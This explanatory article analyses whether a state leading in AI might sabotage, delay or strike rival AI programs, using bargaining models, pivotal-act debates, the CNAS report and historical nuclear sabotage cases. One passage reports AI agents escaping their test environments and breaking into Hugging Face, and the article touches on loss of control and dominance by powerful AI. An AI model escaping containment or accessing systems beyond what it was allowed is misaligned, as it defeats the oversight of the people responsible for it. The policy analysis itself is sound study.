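# Using a temporary AI lead to disable or delay rival AI programs

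## What does it mean to use an AI lead against a rival's AI program?

An AI lead is the time a trailing AI program would need to match what the leading program can do now. A program here means the chips, buildings, electricity, people, know-how and money that a country or company uses to build its most capable AI models. American companies have led since 2023, with Chinese companies some months behind. The leader can use a head start of that size to stay ahead, or to slow, damage or stop the program that is catching up. Some strategists now treat the second use as a real possibility.

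A state that is seven months ahead and expects its rival to catch up within a year can speed up its own AI program or try to slow the rival's. Speeding up means giving its own laboratories more chips and money, and perhaps spending less time testing whether new models are safe. This works only if the state can outpace a rival that learns from its results. Slowing the rival could involve anything from a trade ban to a covert cyberattack to a missile strike. It requires no discoveries at home, but it is a hostile act, and the rival may have nuclear weapons.

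*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes hostile options ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers, for example with missiles or drones. Its main proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), treats sabotage as a threat that deters any state from bidding for dominance. But the two precedents it cites for preventive action were both plans for the stronger side to stop a rising one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

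### The parts of an AI program

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. The computing power they supply, or "compute", depends on a long physical supply chain. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put chips and the equipment for making them at the base of this chain, because they determine how much compute each side can field. Taiwan is central to the production of advanced AI chips, so a vital part of the American program lies outside American territory. The finished chips go into data centers, which need continuous electricity to run and cool the hardware, as ARI's *The Weakest Link* explains. An attacker could therefore stop a data center by cutting its power, without damaging the chips. Power is also China's strongest input. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, TIME reports, but it is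 short of chips.

Model weights and algorithms, two other parts of an AI program, are information. Weights are the numbers a training run produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Algorithms here are the methods a laboratory uses to get more capability from the same compute. Destroying either is hard because copies survive in backups and in people's heads. Stealing them is easier, but theft leaves the victim's program running, so it mostly suits a follower who wants to catch up. A leader who wants to harm a rival's weights or algorithms has to corrupt them, for instance by interfering with a training run so that the resulting model performs badly.

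Researchers hold much of an AI program's unpublished knowledge, and a leader can draw them away from a rival peacefully. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang notes that higher salaries and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to the United States. Money pays for everything else an AI program needs. Brookings compares the approximately $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent in 2025.

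### Terms from the study of war

Most of the vocabulary for attacks on these parts comes from older debates about nuclear weapons.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | An attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later | The strike on China's nuclear program that Washington considered in the early 1960s |
| Preemptive attack | An attack on a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack | Israel's bombing of Egyptian airfields in June 1967, as Egyptian forces massed in Sinai |
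| Sabotage | Deliberate damage to a rival's program, covert or open, short of general war | An intelligence service secretly degrades a rival's training run |
| Deterrence | Using threats or defences to persuade a rival not to begin something | Each of two nuclear powers holds back because the other could destroy it in return |
| Compellence | Using threats to make a rival do something, or stop something already under way | The American demand in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba |

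A leader's attack on a trailing AI program would nearly always be preventive, meaning that its target is a rival about to become stronger. A preemptive attack targets a rival that is about to attack, and international lawyers who accept any right to strike first generally limit it to this case. Some AI papers use "preemptive" for both.

Whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence depends on what the rival is already doing. A state is attempting deterrence if it threatens to sabotage any future project to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), and compellence if it orders a rival to halt a training run in progress. Thomas Schelling, the economist who coined the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), thought it was usually harder than deterrence, partly because the other government has to give way visibly.

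The value of attacking a rival to protect a lead depends on what the lead could bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He argued that whether the front-runner would get one depended largely on how the length of its lead compared with the time needed to go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A project with a lead of a few months could complete that transition alone if it took days or weeks, but several projects would probably go through it side by side if it took decades. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two possible gains from a lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, and a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well.

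*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It says the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. A government that accepts this argument has much less reason to attack over a gap of months than one that expects the fast passage Bostrom describes.

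### Why a lead might shrink or grow

Followers have the advantage of knowing what already works. Laboratories publish some of their ideas, and some companies release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Followers can also copy a stronger model through "adversarial distillation", which CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes as gaining unauthorized access to the model and extracting its capabilities, typically by training a new model on its answers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, adds that Chinese companies benefit from smuggled Nvidia chips and from Nvidia chips they rent in data centers just outside China. The smuggling may be substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips entering China through Malaysia.

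Espionage could work faster than any of these. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets, and argues that the leading labs are not on track to withstand state espionage.

Automated AI research has the opposite effect. As models do more of the designing and testing of new models, a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Speed increases less than compute because research can't be split perfectly into parallel tasks. If that rate held and nothing leaked, each year would add about eleven months to the lead, measured in the follower's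 research time.

It is far from certain that having more compute will widen a country's AI lead. Epoch AI's measurements show that Chinese models stayed between four and 14 months behind American ones from 2023 to 2025, though American companies had far more compute throughout. Copying may have cancelled much of that advantage, or AI may not yet have done enough of the research for extra compute to widen the gap. The second explanation is becoming less plausible as models improve. This matters to a leader considering sabotage, because a lead that is about to widen by itself hardly needs an attack to protect it.

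### The gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many test scores into a single index of capability. On that index, every leading model from 2023 through December 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

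Estimates from November 2026 are higher. Freedom Frequency puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine. Parekh has the lead growing to nine months, from between three and six, after Washington and the American laboratories acted in the same month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. These figures come from commentators and are less systematic than the index.

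Other measures make the countries look nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) reports, from Stanford University's AI Index, a performance gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. Both kinds of figure can be right, because a small difference in score may represent many months of work when scores are close to the maximum. The choice of tests matters too. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat one American model, Opus 4.8, on 30 of them and a stronger one, Claude Fable 5, on 12. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, but a government deciding whether to attack would want to know about its rival's unreleased models.

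The gap in compute is much larger. According to Epoch AI's October figures, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker. Estimates of the overall US-to-China ratio range from roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency to about nine to one in Parrack, depending on the counting method.

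*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a large data center complex at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, run by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimate that Horinger has computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centers in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

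Closing such a gap takes years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the operating buildings at $6.4 billion and finds that earlier buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. It projects the equivalent of 141,000 H100s at the site by early 2028. Chip supply looks even worse for China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its expected domestic supply of the necessary memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

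The United States leads by several years in compute but only a few months in research. Parrack regards the compute lead as the real American advantage and the research lead as the fragile part.

### Companies and states

The American lead belongs to companies, which can use it against competitors in ordinary commercial ways, by hiring their researchers, outbidding them for chips, refusing them service and blocking accounts that appear to be distilling the companies' models. The companies turn to governments for anything stronger. Anthropic, for example, has called on policymakers to tighten controls on advanced compute for Chinese laboratories and to disrupt their distillation of American models.

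Companies no longer lack the technical ability to attack a rival's AI program. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was an accident, but a company that deliberately did the same to a foreign laboratory would be committing a crime in most countries, including its own. It would also face the other state's response without an army or diplomats.

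A state has intelligence services, armed forces and the legal power to order or forbid. It can also plan for acts that no company could admit to planning. CNAS advises Washington to hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. But the state depends on its companies for the most capable models, including any it would want for a cyberattack. The companies' data centers would be obvious targets for retaliation, so private firms could suffer much of the damage from a sabotage campaign that the government started.

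### Delay and reaction

Any campaign against a rival's AI program delays the rival and provokes a reaction. In the simplest case, both effects can be measured in months. If the leader starts L months ahead, the attack delays the rival by D months, and the leader loses R months to retaliation and diverted effort, then the new lead is L + D − R. A state that starts seven months ahead, delays its rival by six months and loses four itself ends up nine months ahead. If it loses eight months instead, it ends up five months ahead and would have done better to leave the rival alone.

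Some of a rival's reactions can't be measured in months gained or lost. The rival may retaliate with force elsewhere, or it may start to care more about AI. According to CNAS, AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not yet the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. A foreign attack on Chinese data centers could make it one.

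## Why would a leader attack rather than stay ahead?

Staying ahead through research takes money and electricity, but attacking could start a war between nuclear powers, so a leader would need a strong reason to prefer it. Writers on AI strategy discuss three: keeping a monopoly on AGI, stopping a rival from gaining dominance, and stopping a project that might lose control of its AI. A government could easily have all three reasons at once.

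### Monopoly, dominance and safety

A state that wants to keep a monopoly already has AGI, or expects to have it soon, and attacks so that nobody else gets it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes the belief behind this, that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage over its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller regard a race driven by that belief as a danger to the United States itself.

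A leader with no wish to dominate might still attack because it fears being dominated by a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds and controls a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its peers, who may sabotage the project to protect themselves. This reasoning applies mostly to a trailing power, but a leader that expects to be overtaken can reason the same way. Anthropic, which doesn't propose any attack, says a Chinese lead in particular would worry it because authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might remove that need.

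The safety motive applies even to a rival with good intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried race endangers every other state. A leader might therefore want to stop a project run by an ally or by a company in its own country. Rivals can make the same argument about the leader, which is further along and may be taking just as many risks.

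### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, makes the most radical version of the safety argument. He expects that within about three months to two years of one project getting AGI, too many others will have it, and one careless project would be enough to destroy the world. He concludes that the first project must use its AGI to prevent this, since nobody has found another way. He calls such a step a "pivotal act". His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful an adequate act would have to be. He would want the AI to do the least dangerous thing that would work.

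The term "pivotal act" is deliberately narrow because, as *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains, people who learn that their favourite project matters less than they had hoped are tempted to argue that it could still be relevant somehow. For example, a machine that told mathematicians which statements are provable would be one useful input among many, but it would not by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

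The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) that the first developer of AGI should not forcibly shut down everyone else. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some later project would probably build an unsafe one if the world let it. But he thinks a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything alone, by force, at the last minute.

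Much of Critch's objection is about the harm a plan to attack does before it is carried out. He argues that a team planning to shut down all its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and that these people will work badly with other institutions and eventually with each other. Some will leave and reveal the plan. Competitors who learn of it will fear for their property and physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the team does obtain a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before others can defend themselves.

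Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computing hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but that AGI developers should not be the ones to plan for their use. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that many actors could reach the same result together without extreme measures. According to one commenter's paraphrase, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's own example of such a process still needed steps far outside mainstream politics. Yudkowsky has since called for a treaty enforced by airstrikes if necessary, which would leave the decision to governments acting together.

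Critch was writing about companies, and his argument is somewhat weaker for states. Governments already assume that rival intelligence services plan hostile acts, so they learn less from discovering one more plan. Such plans still seem to encourage racing to some degree, because a rival that expects an attack on its data centers has reason to move faster and more secretly. A leader can therefore suffer some of the consequences of an attack that it never carries out.

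### The commitment problem

War destroys value, so two governments that understand their situation should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why they sometimes fail. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which arises because a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced many wars to this problem and showed that it depends on large, rapid shifts in power.

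A two-period model shows how a leader might weigh an attack. In each period, the leader and its rival divide a prize worth 1, which represents the wealth and influence that AI brings. If the leader attacks in the first period, it wins with probability p and takes both periods' prizes. If it loses, it gets neither. The war subtracts cL from the leader's total either way, so attacking is worth 2p − cL on average.

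If the leader holds off, the most the rival can concede in the first period is the whole prize, 1. By the second period the rival has grown stronger, and the leader's chance of winning a war has changed to p2. The rival could fight at that point and expect 1 − p2 − cR, where cR is its own cost of war. It will accept no less than this in a settlement, so the leader can keep at most p2 + cR. The leader therefore attacks if

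2p − cL > 1 + p2 + cR

If p = 0.9, p2 = 0.5 and each side's costs are 0.1, attacking is worth 1.7 to the leader and peace is worth at most 1.6, so the leader attacks. Both sides would be better off with a deal in which the rival gives up the whole first prize and promises the leader 0.75 of the second. The leader would then get 1.75, and the rival would get 0.25 rather than the 0.1 it can expect if the leader attacks. But the rival won't keep the promise, because once the second period arrives it can expect 0.4 from fighting, which is more than the 0.25 it would get from the deal.

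Fairly small changes prevent the war. If the leader loses 0.3 in the fighting instead of 0.1, attacking is worth only 1.5 and the leader holds off. With that loss back at 0.1, the leader attacks only if p2 is below 0.6. If p2 is 0.5, it attacks only if p is above 0.85.

A leader may have little reason to be confident that an attack on a large, nuclear-armed country would succeed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress may not be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

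Poor intelligence could also make war more likely, because the leader acts on its guess about p2. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining theory to a conflict between AI systems and people, and expects information failures partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Governments face much the same difficulty in judging each other's unreleased models. A leader that overestimates its rival's rise may start a war it would not have started had it known the true p2.

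### If an attack buys only delay

In the model, victory removes the rival for good, but an attack on an AI program would more likely just delay it. Suppose that a successful attack shuts the rival out for a fraction d of the second period, after which the rival is as strong as it would have been without the attack. With the original numbers, attacking is then worth 1.34 + 0.36d, which beats peace only if the delay covers more than about 72% of the second period.

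Covert sabotage may be less risky, because a leader whose cyberattack fails doesn't necessarily lose everything. If it loses only the cost of the attempt, cL, sabotage is worthwhile whenever 0.36d is greater than cL, where d is the share of the second period that the delay covers. The delay has to cover 28% of that period if the cost is 0.1, and 83% if it is 0.3.

| Assumptions (p = 0.9, p2 = 0.5 and costs of 0.1, except as stated) | Value of attacking | Value of peace | Leader's choice |
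|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.70 | 1.60 | Attack |
| Attacking costs the leader 0.3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | Hold off |
| The lead does not shrink (p2 = 0.9) | 1.70 | 2.00 | Hold off |
| Victory buys a delay of half the second period | 1.52 | 1.60 | Hold off |
| Sabotage buys the same delay, and failure costs only 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.60 | Attack |

A leader that can gain only time therefore has much more reason to try low-risk, deniable sabotage than to start a war. But it has to be right that the sabotage will do it little harm, which depends mostly on how the rival responds. The rival also recovers, perhaps with better defences, and the leader then faces the same decision again.

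### How likely is a preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined how continued rapid progress toward AGI could affect international stability. They identified variables that shape the pressure for preventive military action, applied them to AGI, and analysed three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state appears more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the finding about monopolies.

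The two-period model suggests a possible reason for that ranking. A state that already has AGI might use it in the attack, which would raise p and lower cL, and it knows what it stands to lose. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act earlier, without its own AGI and before anyone can be sure that the rival's project will work. The model is also consistent with the low overall probability, since an attack requires a high chance of success, a steep expected decline and tolerable costs all at once. Both the ranking and the probability are judgements based on reasoning through scenarios, because no state has yet been seen with an AGI monopoly.

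In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. If so, a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks fast competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

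### The CNAS report and its reception

These arguments reached a wider public in September 2026, after the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* came out on 27 August. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the report. Of its nine recommendations, the one that drew attention is a scenario exercise on stopping China from developing AGI, but none is to attack China. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI and a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

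According to press coverage, Stokes discusses attacks as options. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leading state's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports that Stokes called military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. The *South China Morning Post*, whose story much of the other coverage drew on, reported that the options included preventive strikes on data centers before China reached AGI. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

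In these passages the United States has fallen behind or is about to. Stokes worries about a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. His argument is therefore based on fear of a rival's dominance, and it offers little support for an attack by a secure leader that wants to protect its monopoly.

Headlines left out most of this. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presented its title as the official's advice. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("mad proposal", 2026) told German readers that Stokes was proposing strikes. Preparing to consider an attack is different from proposing one, though a Chinese reader might reasonably find the difference small.

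William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to strike data centers because of how China might or might not use them in the future. He warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Stokes himself accepted that such strikes could lead to full-scale war, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項*, a report by the Taiwanese news site yam News (2026).

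Chinese commentators varied in tone. The news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), noted that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but said that openly discussing strikes poisoned the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, appeared in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the talk of strikes to American anxiety. WinFuture reports, without naming an outlet, that Chinese state media equated the idea with terrorism.

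The harshest response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026). Hu wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He said it should hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and also use conventionally armed long-range missiles to hit targets in the United States. He wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and hoped that a Chinese think tank would publish a matching proposal. He said his aim was to make Americans afraid even to think of such an attack.

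In the model's terms, Hu wants to raise cL, which is the usual aim of deterrence. His column also fits Critch's prediction that even planning to shut down rivals makes them more hostile. The column is weak evidence, because Hu is retired, was writing as a private citizen and had been urging a larger arsenal for years. Hu himself noted that officials on both sides avoid discussing such a showdown in public. According to yam News, the two governments were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety that month.

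### Is there enough to fight for?

Stokes's report also gives reasons not to attack. He expects AGI to affect the balance of power in five ways: through economic growth, control of the information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects. He sees limits to each, and loss of control could weaken the state that built the AGI. He also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, in which case a leader might not know whether it has a monopoly to protect.

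Fearon, whose work supplies the logic of preventive attack, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared nuclear adversary's arsenal in a first strike or defend itself perfectly against nuclear attack. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could test a solution under real conditions. The adversary could respond with decoys, random movements, other ways of delivering its weapons, and systems disconnected from outside networks. Even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

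If he is right, the prizes in the two-period model are too large. Suppose each is worth v instead of 1, while the cost of war stays the same. With the original numbers, the leader attacks only if 0.3v is greater than 0.2, so v must be above two-thirds. A government that halves its estimate of what AGI dominance is worth should therefore not attack, even if it still expects to lose its lead.

The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues more broadly that Washington wrongly assumes it is in a single decisive race like the one to build the atomic bomb. A leader that wins a monopoly still faces the risks of its own program. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a game-theory model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

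None of this will restrain a government that doesn't believe it. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AGI, regardless of what it can do. A disarming first strike may not be technically feasible, but a leader who fears that a rival will soon be able to launch one could still attack to prevent it.

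## What did past campaigns against rival weapons programs achieve?

Governments have attacked before because they feared a rival's future weapon, and nearly all the well-documented campaigns were against nuclear programs. The attackers usually destroyed their targets, but they were much worse at judging how long the damage would delay the rival, or whether the rival was building a weapon at all.

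### The attacks on Vemork

The German army began a research program on nuclear fission in September 1939. One of its aims was a reactor, which could supply energy and turn uranium into plutonium, a material for atomic bombs. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a "moderator", a substance that slows neutrons down so that they split more atoms. The Americans used very pure graphite. German graphite was too impure. The scientists worked out how to refine it further, but the army's weapons office refused to pay for trials (Waltham 1998, *An Early History of Heavy Water*). The remaining option was heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

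In 1940 Germany seized the world's only industrial-scale heavy water plant, at Vemork in southern Norway, where the company Norsk Hydro produced heavy water as a by-product of making fertilizer. By the end of 1941 the plant was making about four kilograms a day. German scientists thought one reactor would need four to five tons, or roughly three years of output at that rate. Two of them proposed a second plant inside Germany, but the army preferred Norway because it was cheaper, so the whole German reactor effort depended on Vemork.

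The Allies attacked this supply four times.

| Attack | Deaths | Effect on the heavy water supply |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Freshman, November 1942 | 41 British and Allied servicemen | None |
| Operation Gunnerside, February 1943 | None | About 500 kg lost, and production stopped for two to six months |
| American bombing, November 1943 | 22 Norwegian civilians | Little direct damage by most accounts, but Germany ended production there |
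| Sinking of the ferry *Hydro*, February 1944 | 14 Norwegians and four Germans | Last shipment to Germany lost |

These figures add up to 81 deaths. The chronology *Vemork Heavy Water Plant* gives 92 for the whole campaign.

In Operation Freshman, the British sent engineers in two gliders to attack the plant at Vemork. Both gliders crashed in bad weather far from the plant. The Germans executed the survivors and found a map that identified Vemork as the target. The failure made the next attempt harder. Claus Helberg, one of four Norwegians who had parachuted in ahead of the gliders, wrote in *The Vemork Action* (1947) that the Germans doubled the guard posts, laid mines and installed floodlights.

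Three months later, nine Norwegian commandos climbed down into the gorge below the plant, crossed the river and came up the far side, a route the Germans thought impassable. Some of them got into the basement and blew up the heavy water equipment. None of the nine was killed or captured. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017), the plant was working again by May 1943, though Norsk Hydro's *1943 The Heroes of Telemark* puts the rebuilding time at up to six months. The explosion destroyed 500 kg of heavy water, about four months' output. With the repair time included, Germany lost between six and ten months of heavy water production.

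General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted to finish the job by bombing the plant. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist who had helped design the plant and was planning sabotage from London, had opposed bombing because the town below was close to tanks of liquid ammonia and the heavy water equipment lay under layers of concrete. About 140 American bombers attacked on 16 November 1943. At least 600 of the 711 bombs dropped in the main raid missed the plant. Norsk Hydro's history says the raid completely destroyed the electrolysis plant, but Waltham and the museum describe the damage to the heavy water equipment as minimal.

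The bombing worked anyway, because it led the Germans to decide to move the heavy water to Germany. They expected more raids and, Waltham reports, feared for the explosives production at the same site. Norwegian saboteurs then sank the ferry carrying the heavy water across a lake. Most of the barrels were only 0.5 to 1% heavy water, and the whole cargo contained about 500 kg of it, roughly a tenth of what a reactor needed.

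Germany never replaced Vemork as a source of heavy water. Disputes with the chemical company I.G. Farben over prices and patents held up plans for a domestic plant for a year. The last German reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1,400 kg of heavy water and did not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. The campaign harmed German reactor research, mostly because the army had declined to pay for a second source when it still could.

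### A bomb effort that Germany had already declined

Reactor research was a long way from a bomb. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* explains that in the winter of 1941–42 the German army asked its scientists for the first time when it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. The army kept the research going at laboratory scale and ruled out the industrial effort that a bomb required. Operation Freshman took place in November 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the bomb project had already ended by that autumn.

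In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue that a German bomb program never started. They put Germany's wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Using American costs and timetables, they conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that it might have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940.

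Enough heavy water for one reactor would have contributed little toward a bomb. The first American heavy water reactor used about 6,300 kg and ran at 0.3 megawatts. A reactor makes roughly three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, so one running at that power would have needed more than 75 years to make the roughly 6.3 kg used in the Nagasaki bomb.

Historians still disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, thinks they worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues strongly disagree, noting that nobody in Germany ever worked out how a bomb would function. Both sides agree that the German state made no large-scale attempt to build a bomb, so the commandos can't have stopped one. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that the sabotage "may very well have prevented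 a German victory", which is hard to reconcile with this evidence.

Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe, investigated what German scientists had achieved. Its members seized materials, interrogated physicists, collected some 400 secret reports and took apart the last experimental reactor. They found no evidence that bomb development had reached even a preliminary stage. In November 1944, after all four attacks on the heavy water supply were over, documents captured at Strasbourg persuaded Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

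The Allies had very good intelligence on the plant. Tronstad knew the building, and Norwegians who worked there reported on it to London. But the Allies knew almost nothing about decisions in Berlin. They could see that Germany wanted heavy water, which was useful in a reactor, and out of fear they assumed the worst about Germany's plans. A government watching a rival's AI program could easily end up in the same position, since it is far easier to find a data center by satellite than to learn what its owners intend to do with it.

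Attacking was still a reasonable decision. Neal Bascomb, who wrote a history of the sabotage, points out that the Allies did not know how far Germany had got. They were also already at war, so a raid by nine men added almost nothing to the risk of retaliation. A planner who saw even a small chance of a German bomb had good reason to approve the raid. In peacetime, a planner would have to justify starting a war on the same weak evidence.

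Sabotage also explains little of the American lead. The German and American projects had achieved similar results until the summer of 1942, according to the Deutsches Museum, and they diverged when the United States began to invest on a massive scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The United States got ahead by building faster, and attacks on the German project were an inexpensive precaution.

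### Osirak and Syria

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France and not yet started up. Israel had already tried to slow the project by sabotage, and historians widely blame Israel for killing a scientist who worked on it. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes the raid as achieving Israel's immediate aim but arguably failing strategically in the longer term.

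The argument that the raid on Osirak failed relies largely on Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 American invasion. She found that Iraq had no covert weapons program before the raid and started one because of it. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises her evidence that the earlier nuclear effort had lacked direction, that political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best", and that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said in 2003 that the program grew from about 400 specialists to 7,000 after the raid. His reliability is disputed, but a large increase fits the other evidence.

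Braut-Hegghammer also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Without a reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium in secret. A decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb, but it still had none when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program. Defenders of the raid use this finding to argue that Iraq might have built a bomb sooner with a working reactor. Critics reply that Iraq could not have made much plutonium unnoticed, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had tried.

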